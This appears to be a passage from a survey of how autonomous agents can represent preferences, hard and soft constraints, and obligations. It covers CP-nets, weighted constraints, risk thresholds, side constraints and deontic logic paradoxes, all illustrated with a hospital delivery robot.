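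Such lists can greatly reduce the number of statements needed. Fargier and Mengin consider a person who prefers one value of a variable whatever the values of *n* other yes-or-no variables. One statement with a list expresses this, whereas their translation without lists takes 3ⁿ statements, or 59,049 for ten variables. The complete tables of a CP-net can also be longer than necessary. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to play a chime only if all of ten conditions hold. A CP-net needs 1,024 rows for this, but eleven statements are enough, one for the case in which all ten conditions hold and one for each condition that might fail.

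In Fargier and Mengin's general language, a statement can also compare options that differ in several variables at once. In their holiday example, a traveller prefers city 3 to city 1 and flying to driving. These preferences leave open whether flying to city 1 is better than driving to city 3, so the traveller can add a statement that it is. The hospital could settle its dilemma in the same way, without committing to a general view about speed and notice.

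### Weights and ranked goals

Another approach is to give each outcome a score. An additive score, also called an additive utility, cannot express the preference about speed, just as it could not express the nurse's preference about notice. Weighted formulas can, because they attach numbers to combinations:

- tunnel: 2
- tunnel ∧ fast: 1
- ward ∧ slow: 1
- notice: *w*

A trip's score is the sum of the weights of the formulas it satisfies. The four trips without notice score 3, 2, 1 and 0, which ranks them in the same order as the CP-net. A generalized additive utility also sums numbers, but takes them from small tables, here one for route and speed together and another for notice.

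The weight *w* determines every trade-off with notice. "Tunnel, fast, no notice" scores 3 and "tunnel, slow, notice" scores 2 + *w*, so the fast trip ranks higher if *w* is below 1 and the slow one if it is above 1. If the hospital carelessly sets *w* to 5, even "ward, fast, notice" beats "tunnel, fast, no notice", by 5 to 3. The hospital cannot leave the two tunnel trips unranked, since even *w* = 1 makes them equally good. Weights are compact only when preferences have some structure. If all 2ⁿ outcomes have unrelated scores, the hospital needs about 2ⁿ weights.

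Possibilistic logic requires only an order of priority among the goals, such as this one:

1. In the ward, drive slowly.
2. Use the tunnel.
3. In the tunnel, drive fast.
4. Give notice.

The robot ranks each trip by the most important goal that the trip fails. "Tunnel, fast, notice" meets all four goals and comes first. "Tunnel, fast, no notice" fails only the fourth and comes second. The two slow tunnel trips tie for third, because both fail the third goal and the robot then ignores the fourth. The two slow ward trips also tie, so a robot in the ward has no reason to notify the nurse, although the hospital prefers notice on every trip.

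A lexicographic comparison removes these ties. When two trips fail the same most important goal, the robot goes down the list to the first goal that only one of them meets, and prefers the trip that meets it. But a ward trip can never make up for missing the tunnel by meeting lower goals, however many, whereas with weights, enough small advantages can outweigh a large one.

| Language | What the hospital writes | "Tunnel, fast, no notice" or "tunnel, slow, notice"? |
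|---|---|---|
| CP-net | four rankings | incomparable |
| TCP-net | the same, plus "speed is more important than notice" | the fast trip |
| Additive utility | one number per value | cannot express the speed preference |
| Weighted formulas | four formulas with weights | depends on the weight of notice |
| Possibilistic logic | four goals in order | the fast trip |

The last two languages rank every pair of trips, including pairs the hospital has never considered. A complete ranking suits a robot that must act without asking anyone. If a ward manager can answer questions, a CP-net has the advantage that the pairs it leaves unranked show which trade-offs to ask about.

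### Preferences in belief-desire-intention agents

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores beliefs, adopts goals and commits to plans from a library that programmers wrote in advance. Each plan has a context condition, a test on the agent's beliefs that determines when the plan is applicable. If several plans are applicable, many systems take the first one in the program.

Padgham and Singh (2013), in *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans*, describe a workaround in which programmers write preferences as hard constraints. For example, an agent that books travel has one plan for flying and another for taking the train. To make it choose the train for short journeys, the programmer restricts the flying plan to distances over 500 kilometres. If the train is full, the agent cannot book a flight instead.

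One way to express conditional preferences is to give each plan a default value and a list of formulas, each with a value that replaces the default when the formula is true. For example, flying has a default of 5, which becomes 7 for an airline with more than four stars and −10 during a volcanic ash warning. The train has a default of 3, which becomes 8 for journeys under 500 kilometres. The agent then prefers the train for short journeys but can still fly if the train is full.

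When several formulas are true, the agent must combine their values, and the method it uses can change its decision. Suppose there is an ash warning, the airline has five stars and the journey is long. If the agent adds the values, flying scores 7 − 10 = −3 and the agent takes the train. If it takes the maximum, which Padgham and Singh offer for formulas that overlap in meaning, flying scores 7 and the agent books the flight despite the warning.

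Preferences that depend on each other, like those for speed and route, need a value for each combination. For a traveller who likes direct flights under 14 hours but wants one stop on longer ones, Padgham and Singh assign a value to each of the four combinations of flight length and stops. They built the system as an add-on for the agent platform JADEX, with a working example, which shows that an existing BDI language can support such preferences with little change. They had not yet tested whether non-programmers can choose sensible values. Their language can also state that a higher rating is always better only by listing ranges one by one.

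Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers (2022), in *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents*, use preferences to fill in details that a goal leaves open. Their example agent is told to order a meal, but not where or what. It can choose between two restaurants and among eight combinations of soup, main course and wine. Without preferences, it would take the first option in each case and walk to the Italian restaurant, although it is already in a French one. With them, it stays where it is. It orders fish, vegetable soup and red wine, because it prefers fish in a French restaurant, vegetable soup with fish, and red wine with vegetable soup.

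The agent stores these preferences as rules in the logic programming language Prolog, alongside its beliefs. A rule can therefore depend on the agent's current beliefs, as in "prefer the restaurant where you already are". An ordinary CP-net cannot express such a rule. Unlike some earlier systems, this one does not require programmers to annotate plans with their effects. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues published a working prototype but report no user trials or speed measurements.

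The program by Mohajeriparizi and colleagues compares every option with every other instead of using the efficient sweep from parents to children. This takes about *n* × *m*² steps for *n* rules and *m* options. They point out that this is polynomial. However, *m* doubles with each yes-or-no detail that the goal leaves open. The program can easily compare eight meals, but thirty open details give over a billion options. The sweep would need only thirty steps for the same problem.

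The program printed in the paper also looks for a single rule that ranks one option above another and does not chain rules. That is enough when every combination is available, because any dominated outcome then has an improvement that changes only one variable. It can fail when some combinations are missing. If the hospital robot could choose only between "tunnel, fast, notice" and "ward, slow, notice", no single rule would compare them, since they differ in both route and speed. The program would treat both as most preferred and take whichever came first, although the hospital's tables rank the tunnel trip above "tunnel, slow, notice", and that above the ward trip.

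## Constraints, and whether they are only strong preferences

Without constraints, the robot would make every trip through the tunnel, fast and with notice, because its CP-net ranks that outcome first. Suppose the radio link in the tunnel fails at high speed, so the robot cannot send notice while driving fast there. The hospital's ban on fast driving in the ward corridor also applies. A preference table cannot express either restriction, because it only ranks values against each other.

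A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a finite set of values for each, and constraints. Each constraint names some of the variables and lists the combinations of their values that it allows. A solution gives every variable a value in such a way that all the constraints allow the result. The robot has two constraints:

- On route and speed, the ban allows three of the four combinations, all but "ward, fast".
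- On route, speed and notice, the radio problem allows seven of the eight combinations, all but "tunnel, fast, notice".

Five of the eight outcomes are solutions. A program can solve such problems without listing every outcome. It sets one variable, strikes out the values that the constraints now exclude, and goes back to try another value when a variable has no values left. For instance, once it sets the route to "ward", it strikes out "fast". In the worst case, the search time still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

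*Preferences in constraint satisfaction and optimization* (Rossi, Venable and Walsh, 2008) uses a university timetable to show why hard constraints are not always enough. No teacher can give two classes at once, but a teacher may also want Fridays free. If the timetabler enters every such wish as a hard constraint, there may be no solution. If she leaves the wishes out, the program cannot favor a timetable that teachers like over one they hate. She needs soft constraints, which a solution may break at a stated penalty or loss of satisfaction.

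### Levels of satisfaction

A classical constraint either allows a combination of values or excludes it. *Semiring-Based CSPs and Valued CSPs* (Bistarelli, Montanari and colleagues, 1999) presents a framework in which a constraint instead gives each combination a level of satisfaction. The levels and two operations on them form a c-semiring, written ⟨A, +, ×, **0**, **1**⟩, where A is the set of levels, **0** is the worst level and **1** is the best. The operation × combines the levels that different constraints give to the same outcome. The operation + orders the levels, so that *b* is at least as good as *a*, written *a* ≤ *b*, exactly when *a* + *b* = *b*. Each kind of constraint supplies its own operations for + and ×.

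Both operations give the same result in whatever order one applies them to a list of levels. Combining a level with **1** leaves it unchanged, and combining it with **0** gives **0**. In addition, *a* + *a* = *a* and *a* + **1** = **1**, and × distributes over + as in ordinary arithmetic. It follows that combining levels never improves them:

(*a* × *b*) + *a* = (*a* × *b*) + (*a* × **1**) = *a* × (*b* + **1**) = *a* × **1** = *a*

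By the definition of ≤, this means that *a* × *b* ≤ *a*. Adding a constraint can therefore only make an outcome worse or leave it unchanged, and an outcome that one constraint puts at **0** stays at **0** however well it satisfies the others. Rossi and colleagues note that, as a result, the framework needs an extension to express the preferences of a diner who likes both fish and white wine and should like the two together better than either alone.

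Three familiar kinds of constraint differ only in the levels and operations they use.

| Kind | Levels | How levels combine | Which level is better | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | false and true | "and" | true | false | true |
| Fuzzy | numbers from 0 to 1 | the minimum | the larger | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted | penalties from 0 to ∞ | the sum | the smaller | ∞ | 0 |

Suppose the hospital uses weighted constraints, with a penalty of 2 for giving no notice, 1 for driving slowly in the tunnel and 4 for using the ward corridor. Anything a hard constraint excludes has a penalty of ∞. The last column of the next table swaps the penalties for driving slowly and giving no notice.

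| Trip | No notice 2, slowness 1 | No notice 1, slowness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel, fast, notice | ∞ | ∞ |
| Tunnel, fast, no notice | 2 | **1** |
| Tunnel, slow, notice | **1** | 2 |
| Tunnel, slow, no notice | 3 | 3 |
| Ward, slow, notice | 4 | 4 |
| Ward, slow, no notice | 6 | 5 |
| Ward, fast, with or without notice | ∞ | ∞ |

The hard constraints leave the same two unbeaten trips as the weak battery did, and the CP-net cannot rank them. The robot takes the slow trip with notice under the first set of penalties and the fast trip without notice under the second. Both sets are consistent with the hospital's preference tables, so the choice depends entirely on two numbers that the tables do not contain. If an engineer made up those numbers to get the program running, the engineer, not the hospital, decided which trip the robot takes.

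With fuzzy constraints, a trip's score is the level of its worst feature. Suppose a missing notice has level 0.5, slowness in the tunnel 0.8 and the ward corridor 0.3. The slow tunnel trip with notice ranks first, at 0.8, but the two tunnel trips without notice tie at 0.5, even though one of them is also needlessly slow. Rossi and colleagues call this the drowning effect, and observe that such pessimistic scoring can still be useful in critical applications such as medicine and aerospace. In terms of social welfare, Bistarelli and colleagues compare fuzzy constraints to maximizing the satisfaction of whoever is worst off, and weighted constraints to maximizing total satisfaction.

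The levels need not form a single scale. The hospital could record two penalties for each trip, one for delay and one for giving no notice, and count a trip as better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The fast trip without notice would score (0, 1) and the slow trip with notice (1, 0), so neither would be better than the other, as in the CP-net. The framework's comparison operation takes the better value in each position and returns (0, 0), a level that no permitted trip reaches. A program that used such pairs would have to return a set of best trips unless someone decided which penalty takes priority.

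The choice of operation also affects how a program can search. With "and" or the minimum, the program can derive what several constraints jointly imply and add the result as a new constraint, because repeating a level changes nothing (the minimum of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5). With penalties, the same step would count a penalty twice, since 2 + 2 = 4. A program for weighted constraints can instead store the best trip found so far and abandon any partial trip whose penalty is already higher. Once it has found a trip with a penalty of 1, it can drop the ward corridor as soon as it reaches the penalty of 4.

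### Constraints together with a CP-net

To compare two trips under soft constraints, the robot only has to add up their penalties, but finding the best trip can be very hard. With an acyclic CP-net, finding the best trip is easy, but comparing two trips can be very hard. *Hard and soft constraints for reasoning about qualitative conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Prestwich and colleagues, 2006) studies two ways of using constraint solvers on CP-nets.

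The first turns every preference into a hard constraint that requires the best value. For the robot, these "optimality constraints" are "tunnel", "if tunnel, then fast", "if ward, then slow" and "notice". Domshlak and colleagues prove that an outcome satisfies all of them exactly when no other outcome dominates it. This holds even if the CP-net has cycles, where the sweep from parents to children does not work. In the robot's case, the only solution is "tunnel, fast, notice".

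But the hospital cannot just add the radio problem to this list. The combined list has no solution, because the robot cannot make the only trip that meets all the preferences. A robot that relied on the combined list would conclude that it had no acceptable trip, when it has five.

A CP-net with hard constraints is called a constrained CP-net, and its best outcomes are the permitted ones that no other permitted outcome dominates. To find candidates, the robot can weaken each optimality constraint so that it requires a better value only where the hard constraints permit the change. "Notice" becomes "notice, unless the robot is driving fast in the tunnel", "if tunnel, then fast" becomes "if tunnel and no notice, then fast", and "tunnel" becomes "tunnel, unless the trip is fast and with notice". Exactly two permitted trips satisfy the weakened constraints, the same two that the robot needed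 penalties to choose between. In other problems, a candidate may still be dominated through a chain of improvements that includes a forbidden trip, so the robot may have to compare the candidates with each other. Rossi and colleagues report that a method by Prestwich and others finds all the best outcomes by solving optimality constraints, and that in well-defined cases it needs no such comparisons.

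The second approach translates an acyclic CP-net into penalties. Each variable has a soft constraint. Its penalty is 0 for the preferred value, 1 for the next best and so on, multiplied by the variable's weight. A variable without children has a weight of 1. For any other variable, the program multiplies each child's weight by the number of values that child can take, and adds the results. This makes a parent outweigh its children, as the CP-net requires. Speed and notice have no children, so each has a weight of 1. Route has one child, speed, with two possible values, so its weight is 1 × 2 = 2.

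With these weights, the fast tunnel trip without notice and the slow one with notice both have a penalty of 1, so the translation has turned an incomparable pair into a tie. Domshlak and colleagues also give a version that compares trips variable by variable in a fixed order and never produces ties between different outcomes. In that version, the robot's choice depends on whether the program happens to list speed or notice first. They consider the tie more reasonable because it leaves the choice to the user.

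Neither translation reverses a ranking in the CP-net, but both add rankings that nobody stated. Some change to the ordering is unavoidable if the translation must be quick. A program that could quickly turn every CP-net into soft constraints with exactly the same ordering could also test dominance quickly. Domshlak and colleagues prove that this is impossible unless P = NP, that is, unless computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

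### The argument that constraints are redundant

In the table of penalties, a ban is just a very large number. This suggests that a designer could do without constraints:

1. A constraint divides the options into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
2. For any such division, there is a preference relation that ranks every acceptable option above every unacceptable one and otherwise keeps the agent's existing preferences.
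3. An agent that follows this relation chooses the best acceptable option whenever there is one.
4. So constraints make no difference to what the agent chooses, and preferences are enough.

Philosophers call a similar move "consequentializing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of someone who holds that killing an innocent person is always wrong. One can restate this view as a ranking that puts every outcome in which the agent kills such a person below every outcome in which the agent only lets innocent people die.

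The third step covers only cases in which an acceptable option exists. When none does, a constraint solver reports that there is no solution, and the robot can call for help. A preference relation still ranks some option highest, so the robot would carry out the least bad of the forbidden trips. Penalties of ∞ don't prevent this by themselves, since all the trips would tie and a program that doesn't check for ∞ would take the first. Bistarelli and colleagues avoid this by calling a problem consistent only if its best level is better than **0**, which amounts to keeping a separate test for acceptability.

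A finite penalty works as a ban as long as it exceeds the total penalty the robot could incur by obeying. The robot's ordinary penalties never add up to more than 6, so a penalty of 60 for driving fast in the ward is enough. Suppose the hospital then adds a penalty of 1 for every minute that each patient waits. If driving slowly would make twenty patients wait four minutes longer, it adds a penalty of 80, so the robot speeds through the ward even though nobody decided to lift the ban. To keep the ban in force, the hospital would have to recheck its penalty each time it added a preference. An unlimited penalty removes this weakness, but it causes problems as soon as the robot is uncertain.

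### Absolute bans and small risks

Suppose the robot's map is out of date, and there is a 1% chance that the passage ahead is now part of the ward. The usual way to weigh such a risk is to calculate the expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. The penalty for driving fast in the ward is 60, so the expected penalty for driving fast here is 0.6. That is less than the penalty of 1 for driving slowly in the tunnel, so the robot drives fast. At 2%, the expected penalty is 1.2, so the robot slows down.

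If the penalty for a violation is ∞, any chance of one makes the expected penalty ∞. A sensor can always fail, so every trip has the same expected penalty, and the robot cannot rank a 1% risk above a 99% risk. A lexicographic ranking does better, because it first minimizes the probability of a violation and uses the other penalties only to break ties. But the robot will then accept any delay, even one that makes the medicine useless, to reduce the risk from two in a million to one in a million. The encyclopedia calls this approach implausibly fanatical. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, adds that a rule against any risk of a violation would paralyse an agent, and that the rule would almost never apply if it covered only violations that were certain to happen.

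A natural compromise is a threshold: an action is acceptable if its probability of violating the constraint is below some number *t*. One complaint is that any choice of *t*, such as 0.1% and not 0.2%, looks arbitrary. A more serious difficulty comes from a case by Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers on separate slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting a skier will save that group. The moral theory in question requires killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who threatens others unknowingly. Each skier has the same independent probability *p* of being innocent, so the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

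1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*²

If *t* is 5% and *p* is 4%, this comes to 7.84%, which exceeds *t*. The theory therefore permits shooting each skier but forbids shooting both. Judging each shot separately does not help, because a marksman might be able to hit both skiers with one bullet, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets determines whether shooting them is wrong. The same problem arises for a robot in daily use. If it takes a 0.8% risk of a violation on each of fifty independent trips, every trip falls below a 1% threshold, but the chance of at least one violation is about 33%.

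Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that the threshold should apply to each person at risk, not to the total. That permits both shots, since each skier faces only a 4% risk of being wrongly killed. But several small risks to the same person can add up in the same way. Michael Huemer also objects that such a rule favors exposing many people to a risk just below the threshold over exposing one person to a risk just above it. With a threshold of 1%, it favors a 0.9% risk to each of a thousand people, which on average harms nine of them, over a 1.1% risk to one.

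Lee-Stronach attributes the problem to rules that judge an action only by its own risk. Suppose a robot's only two routes carry risks of 2% and 40%. A threshold of 1% forbids both and gives the robot no reason to prefer the safer one. A rule that compares the options can avoid this. However, Lee-Stronach proves that a constraint cannot hold if the agent maximizes expected value and every good result always adds the same amount, because enough small benefits will outweigh any violation.

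One solution is to cap the benefits. In the encyclopedia's example, the value of saving lives never exceeds 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of lives saved then justifies an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number justifies an act with up to a 10% risk of doing so. The robot's original penalties have this structure, since the benefits are capped at 6 and breaking the ban carries a penalty of 60. The cap must apply to the total benefit of a violation. If it applies to each trip separately, a single violation that saves 6 points on each of eleven later trips saves 66 points, which is more than the penalty, so the robot will commit it.

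To explain why saving one more person should count for less because others have been saved too, Lee-Stronach argues that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong to achieve it, an idea that goes back to Kant. This may justify discounting benefits that come from a violation, but it does not determine the size of the discount, so the designer still has to choose how much risk is acceptable, as with the threshold. Unlike the threshold, discounting lets the robot tell a small risk from a large one when every option is risky.

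### One violation to prevent five

Even without uncertainty, preferring fewer violations differs from obeying a constraint. Suppose a faulty update is about to send five other robots driving fast along the ward corridor, and our robot can stop them only by driving fast down the same corridor to reach a switch. It will go if it prefers outcomes with fewer violations, since one is fewer than five, but not if it treats the ban on driving fast there as what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a side constraint.

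The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the idea with a rule that A may not kill B, even if this is the only way to prevent W from killing X, Y and Z. Critics find this paradoxical because, if killing is wrong for its bad results, three killings must be worse than one. Nozick rejects the premise that bad results are what make killing wrong. On his view, each person has a life of their own, which others may not sacrifice for someone else's benefit. B would lose that protection if A were allowed to kill B to save the others. Nozick left open whether the constraint still holds when keeping it would lead to "catastrophic moral horror".

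Whether the hospital wants a side constraint depends on why it has the rule. A speed limit is meant to prevent collisions, so one fast trip that prevents five others is probably worth making. A rule against pushing patients out of the way might protect each patient from being treated as an obstacle to other people's care, which is much closer to Nozick's concern.

Defenders of the redundancy argument can reply that the outcomes were described too coarsely. If each outcome records who drove fast as well as how many robots did, the hospital can rank every outcome in which this robot drove fast below every outcome in which it did not, and the robot will leave the switch alone. But the robot might be able to prevent five future violations of its own by committing one now. All the outcomes in question then contain a violation by this robot, and if fewer violations are better, it will commit the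 one. To reproduce the side constraint, the outcome must also record when the robot drove fast, and the ranking must put one violation now below any number later, which means that the ranking has to change as time passes.

So the reply matches the constraint's verdicts, but it needs a different ranking for each robot and each moment. The hospital gains little from this, since it has to know what the constraint forbids before it can write the ranking, and a nurse could check "never push a patient aside" far more easily than such a ranking. On some moral views, the outcome has to record even more. If a robot speeds blindly round a corner and happens to hit nobody, it may still seem to have wronged the people it endangered. The outcome would then have to include how likely a collision was. Standard expected utility theory does not allow this, because it requires the value of a result not to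 depend on how probable the other results were.

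## Obligations, permissions and prohibitions

Parent and van der Torre point out in *Detachment in Normative Systems* (2017) that a driver who breaks the speed limit still has a duty to obey it. A preference can't capture this because acting against it is not a violation, and a hard constraint can't because it gives no guidance to a hospital robot that is already making a forbidden trip. An obligation remains in force after a violation, so the hospital can add rules for limiting the damage.

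### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces its modern form to work that von Wright published in 1951. The best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds an operator O to propositional logic. O p means that p ought to be the case. Two further operators are abbreviations:

- permission: P p = ¬O¬p, so p is permissible if its absence is not obligatory;
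- prohibition: F p = O¬p, so p is forbidden if its absence is obligatory.

Three principles govern O:

- distribution: O(p → q) → (O p → O q);
- no conflicts: O p → ¬O¬p;
- necessitation: if p is a logical truth, then O p is one too.

The semantics classes some possible worlds as acceptable. O p is true when p holds in all of them, and P p is true when p holds in at least one. For the robot, the worlds are its eight outcomes. If its only duty is to keep out of the ward corridor, the four tunnel outcomes are acceptable. "O tunnel" is then true even while the robot drives through the ward. "P fast" is true because two of the four acceptable outcomes are fast. The semantics also requires at least one acceptable world. This rules out conflicting obligations, because if O p and O ¬p were both true, p would have to be both true and false in that world.

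### Ross's paradox

In 1941 Alf Ross noticed that a duty to mail a letter leads to a duty to mail it or burn it:

1. O mail (premise)
2. mail → (mail ∨ burn) (logical truth)
3. O(mail → (mail ∨ burn)) (from 2, by necessitation)
4. O mail → O(mail ∨ burn) (from 3, by distribution)
5. O(mail ∨ burn) (from 1 and 4)

Burning the letter satisfies line 5. Defenders of the logic reply that line 5 sounds wrong only because nobody who knew line 1 would state something weaker, and that burning the letter still violates line 1. This reply works for an agent that checks each action against all its duties together, but not for one that checks each duty separately. Other logicians reject the principle that whatever follows from a duty is also a duty. But then a robot with a duty to drive slowly and give notice could no longer conclude that it ought to drive slowly.

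### Chisholm's four sentences

Roderick Chisholm published a more damaging case in 1963:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- Jones does not go.

The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which states what an agent ought to do if it violates another obligation. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. With *g* for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them", they lead to a contradiction:

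1. O g (premise)
2. O(g → t) (premise)
3. ¬g → O¬t (premise)
4. ¬g (premise)
5. O g → O t (from 2, by distribution)
6. O t (from 1 and 5)
7. O¬t (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬t (from 6, by no conflicts)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Rewriting the premises doesn't help, because a sentence that seemed to add something then becomes redundant. If line 2 becomes g → O t, it follows from line 4, because the logic counts any "if" sentence with a false condition as true. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1, just as Ross's conclusion follows from the duty to mail the letter.

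Dropping the no-conflicts principle does not help, because lines 6 and 7 remain, and from them one can derive a duty to do anything at all, such as a duty for Jones to rob the neighbours. For any *r*, the sentence ¬t → (t → r) is a logical truth, so O¬t yields O(t → r), which together with O t yields O r.

### The robot in the wrong corridor

Suppose the hospital tells the robot that it must not enter the ward corridor, but must go slowly if it does, and the robot enters anyway.

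1. O¬ward (premise)
2. ward → O slow (premise)
3. ward (premise)
4. O slow (from 2 and 3)
5. O(¬ward ∧ slow) (from 1 and 4)

According to line 5, the robot ought to be out of the ward and driving slowly, so only slow tunnel trips are acceptable, but the hospital wanted slow driving only in the ward. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes the same "pragmatic oddity" for a broken promise, where the logic yields a duty both to keep the promise and to apologize for breaking it.

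If the hospital adds that the robot ought to drive fast when it keeps out of the ward, the case has the same form as Chisholm's. The rules then contradict each other, because they imply that the robot both ought and ought not to drive fast. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the robot could derive permission to do anything when it most needs guidance on how to limit the harm.

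### Conditional obligation over a ranking

Standard deontic logic divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones, whereas the hospital also distinguishes bad from worse. Many logicians therefore use a two-place operator, O(q | p), for "if p, then it ought to be that q". It is true when q holds in all the best outcomes in which p holds. An unconditional obligation concerns the best outcomes overall. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) describes an implementation of one such logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, so software can check this kind of reasoning.

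The robot's CP-net for route and speed already supplies a suitable ranking:

tunnel, fast ≻ tunnel, slow ≻ ward, slow ≻ ward, fast

The best outcome uses the tunnel, the best tunnel outcome is fast, and the best ward outcome is slow. So O tunnel, O(fast | tunnel) and O(slow | ward) are all true without contradiction.

But a robot in the ward cannot go on to conclude "O slow", because the best outcome overall is still a fast one. Logicians distinguish two ways of getting from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one:

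- factual detachment: from p and O(q | p), infer O q;
- deontic detachment: from O p and O(q | p), infer O q.

If a logic allows both factual and deontic detachment, the robot ought to drive slowly because it is in the ward, and fast because it ought to be in the tunnel. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer observe that logicians have responded to Chisholm's case with two quite different conditional operators, each of which captures only part of what "ought" means.

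The ranking supports deontic detachment. Its defenders often add a restricted form of factual detachment, which applies only once p is settled. James Forrester's 1984 example shows why the restriction matters: if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. Doe can still refrain, so the mere fact that he is going to kill her should not give him a duty to do it gently. Likewise, a robot that is only planning to enter the ward should change its plan. The designer has to specify when entry counts as settled, for instance when the robot can no longer turn round.

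Carmo and Jones instead use separate operators for what ought ideally to happen and what ought actually to happen. In the promise case, the person ideally ought to keep the promise and not apologize, but actually ought to apologize. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that an agent cannot follow both instructions.

Conditional duties can also hide violations. O(ward | ward) is trivially true, because the best ward outcomes are ward outcomes. A program that checks only the duties for its present situation will therefore derive that it ought to be where it is. To detect the violation, it must also check the unconditional duty.

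Rules with exceptions cause further problems. In John Horty's example, one ought not to eat with one's fingers, but one ought to do so when served asparagus. In the ranking, no best outcome involves eating with fingers, but all the best outcomes among those with asparagus do. If a best outcome overall included asparagus, it would also be among the best of those with asparagus, so the diner would both use fingers and not use them. No best outcome can therefore include asparagus, which implies that nobody ought to be served any. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) avoids this conclusion by ranking outcomes separately by how normal and how ideal they are. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) also recommends combining the two rankings.

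Parent also needs a test for when one duty overrides another. The two duties must be incompatible, the overriding duty must have the more specific condition, and that condition must be compatible with fulfilling the general duty. The asparagus rule is an exception because a person can be served asparagus and still keep their fingers out of the food. "Kill gently" leaves the ban on killing in force because its condition, that one kills, already violates the ban.

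### Norms as input and output

Input/output logic, which Makinson and van der Torre introduced in 2000, gives up the assumption that norms are true or false. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) explains the motive: a statement can be true, but it makes no sense to call a norm true. The logic stores each norm as a pair of a condition and a duty. The robot has three:

- (always, tunnel)
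- (tunnel, fast)
- (ward, slow)

The simplest version takes the facts as input, collects the duty from every pair whose condition follows from them, and adds whatever those duties imply. For a robot in the ward, the output is "tunnel" and "slow". The norm about driving fast does not apply because the robot is not in the tunnel. Comparing the input "ward" with the output "tunnel" reveals the violation. However, the output also contains the conjunction "tunnel and slow", which is the pragmatic oddity again.

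There are eight basic versions, some of which reuse outputs as inputs. In those, the duty to be in the tunnel triggers the duty to drive fast, which conflicts with the duty to drive slowly. A constrained version removes norms until the output is consistent with the facts. Here it removes (always, tunnel), leaving only "slow" as the output. This is the right instruction for the robot's motors, but it no longer shows that the robot broke a rule. A robot that must also keep an accurate log therefore needs both the constrained and the unconstrained output.

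Because duties appear only as outputs, it is unclear how to express a sentence such as "the robot believes that it ought to drive slowly", or a permission to impose a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the method is difficult to combine with logics of knowledge, which is a drawback if a duty depends on what the robot knows.

### Duties in a preference network

Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues (2022), in *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets*, translate each obligation into a *ceteris paribus* preference for complying with it. They use generalized CP-nets (GCP-nets), whose preference tables may be incomplete. Their example is Cattown, where the mayor has forbidden dogs, and a house must have a fence if, and only if, it has a dog. The resulting network ranks a dog with a fence above a dog without a fence, but ranks having no dog higher still, all else being equal.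 Loreggia and colleagues show that such a set of duties always gives a consistent network.

The robot's table for route and speed has the same form. With the route fixed at "ward", the sweep from parents to children gives "slow", which is factual detachment.

The format has several limits:

- It does not allow deontic detachment. An unconditional duty to drive fast would mean that fast is better on both routes, and the table denies this for the ward.
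- It has no single entry for a duty to do at least one of two things. If a dog needs a fence or a leash, the network needs one entry requiring a leash when there is no fence and another requiring a fence when there is no leash. Each variable is then a parent of the other, so the sweep no longer works.
- It cannot express permission to do something without either requiring it or also permitting its omission.

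As in an ordinary CP-net, breaching a duty on a parent variable counts as worse than breaching one on its child variable, even if nobody chose that ranking. Because a duty and a wish produce the same table entry, a hospital that wants a record of violations should keep its duties in a separate network.

### Three kinds of permission

In standard deontic logic, any action that is not forbidden is permitted, so every action is obligatory, forbidden or optional. Real rulebooks, however, don't cover every action. In Cattown, a rule explicitly lets people choose whether to have a cat, but no rule mentions bobcats. John thinks he may therefore keep a bobcat, while the mayor thinks he should have asked first. They agree about what the rules contain, but John relies on the absence of a prohibition, often called weak permission, whereas the mayor expects an explicit, or strong, permission.

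Loreggia and colleagues represent the rule about cats as indifference and the silence about bobcats as incomparability, but their truth condition for permission sentences does not distinguish the two. In effect, it requires only that having the animal is never strictly worse than not having it, all else being equal, and this holds for both cats and bobcats. A program has to inspect the ranking itself to tell them apart.

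Input/output logic distinguishes three kinds of permission. *Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* (2024) describes negative permission as the absence of a prohibition, and static positive permission as what follows from an explicit permission together with the existing duties. Dynamic positive permission covers whatever the authority could not forbid without forbidding something it has explicitly permitted. If the hospital has explicitly let the robot recharge on the ward, a later ban on entering the ward conflicts with that permission, and a program can alert the hospital. If the rules had not mentioned recharging, the ban would take effect without conflict.

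The designer also has to decide how an agent should treat actions that no rule mentions. If a hospital robot may do anything that isn't prohibited, and no rule mentions the patients' lift, it will use the lift and might share it with a patient on a stretcher. If the robot needs explicit permission for everything, it will have to ask before switching on its lights. A sensible compromise is to require explicit permission only for risky actions, but a language can express this only if it distinguishes "permitted" from "not mentioned", as the policy language AOPL does.

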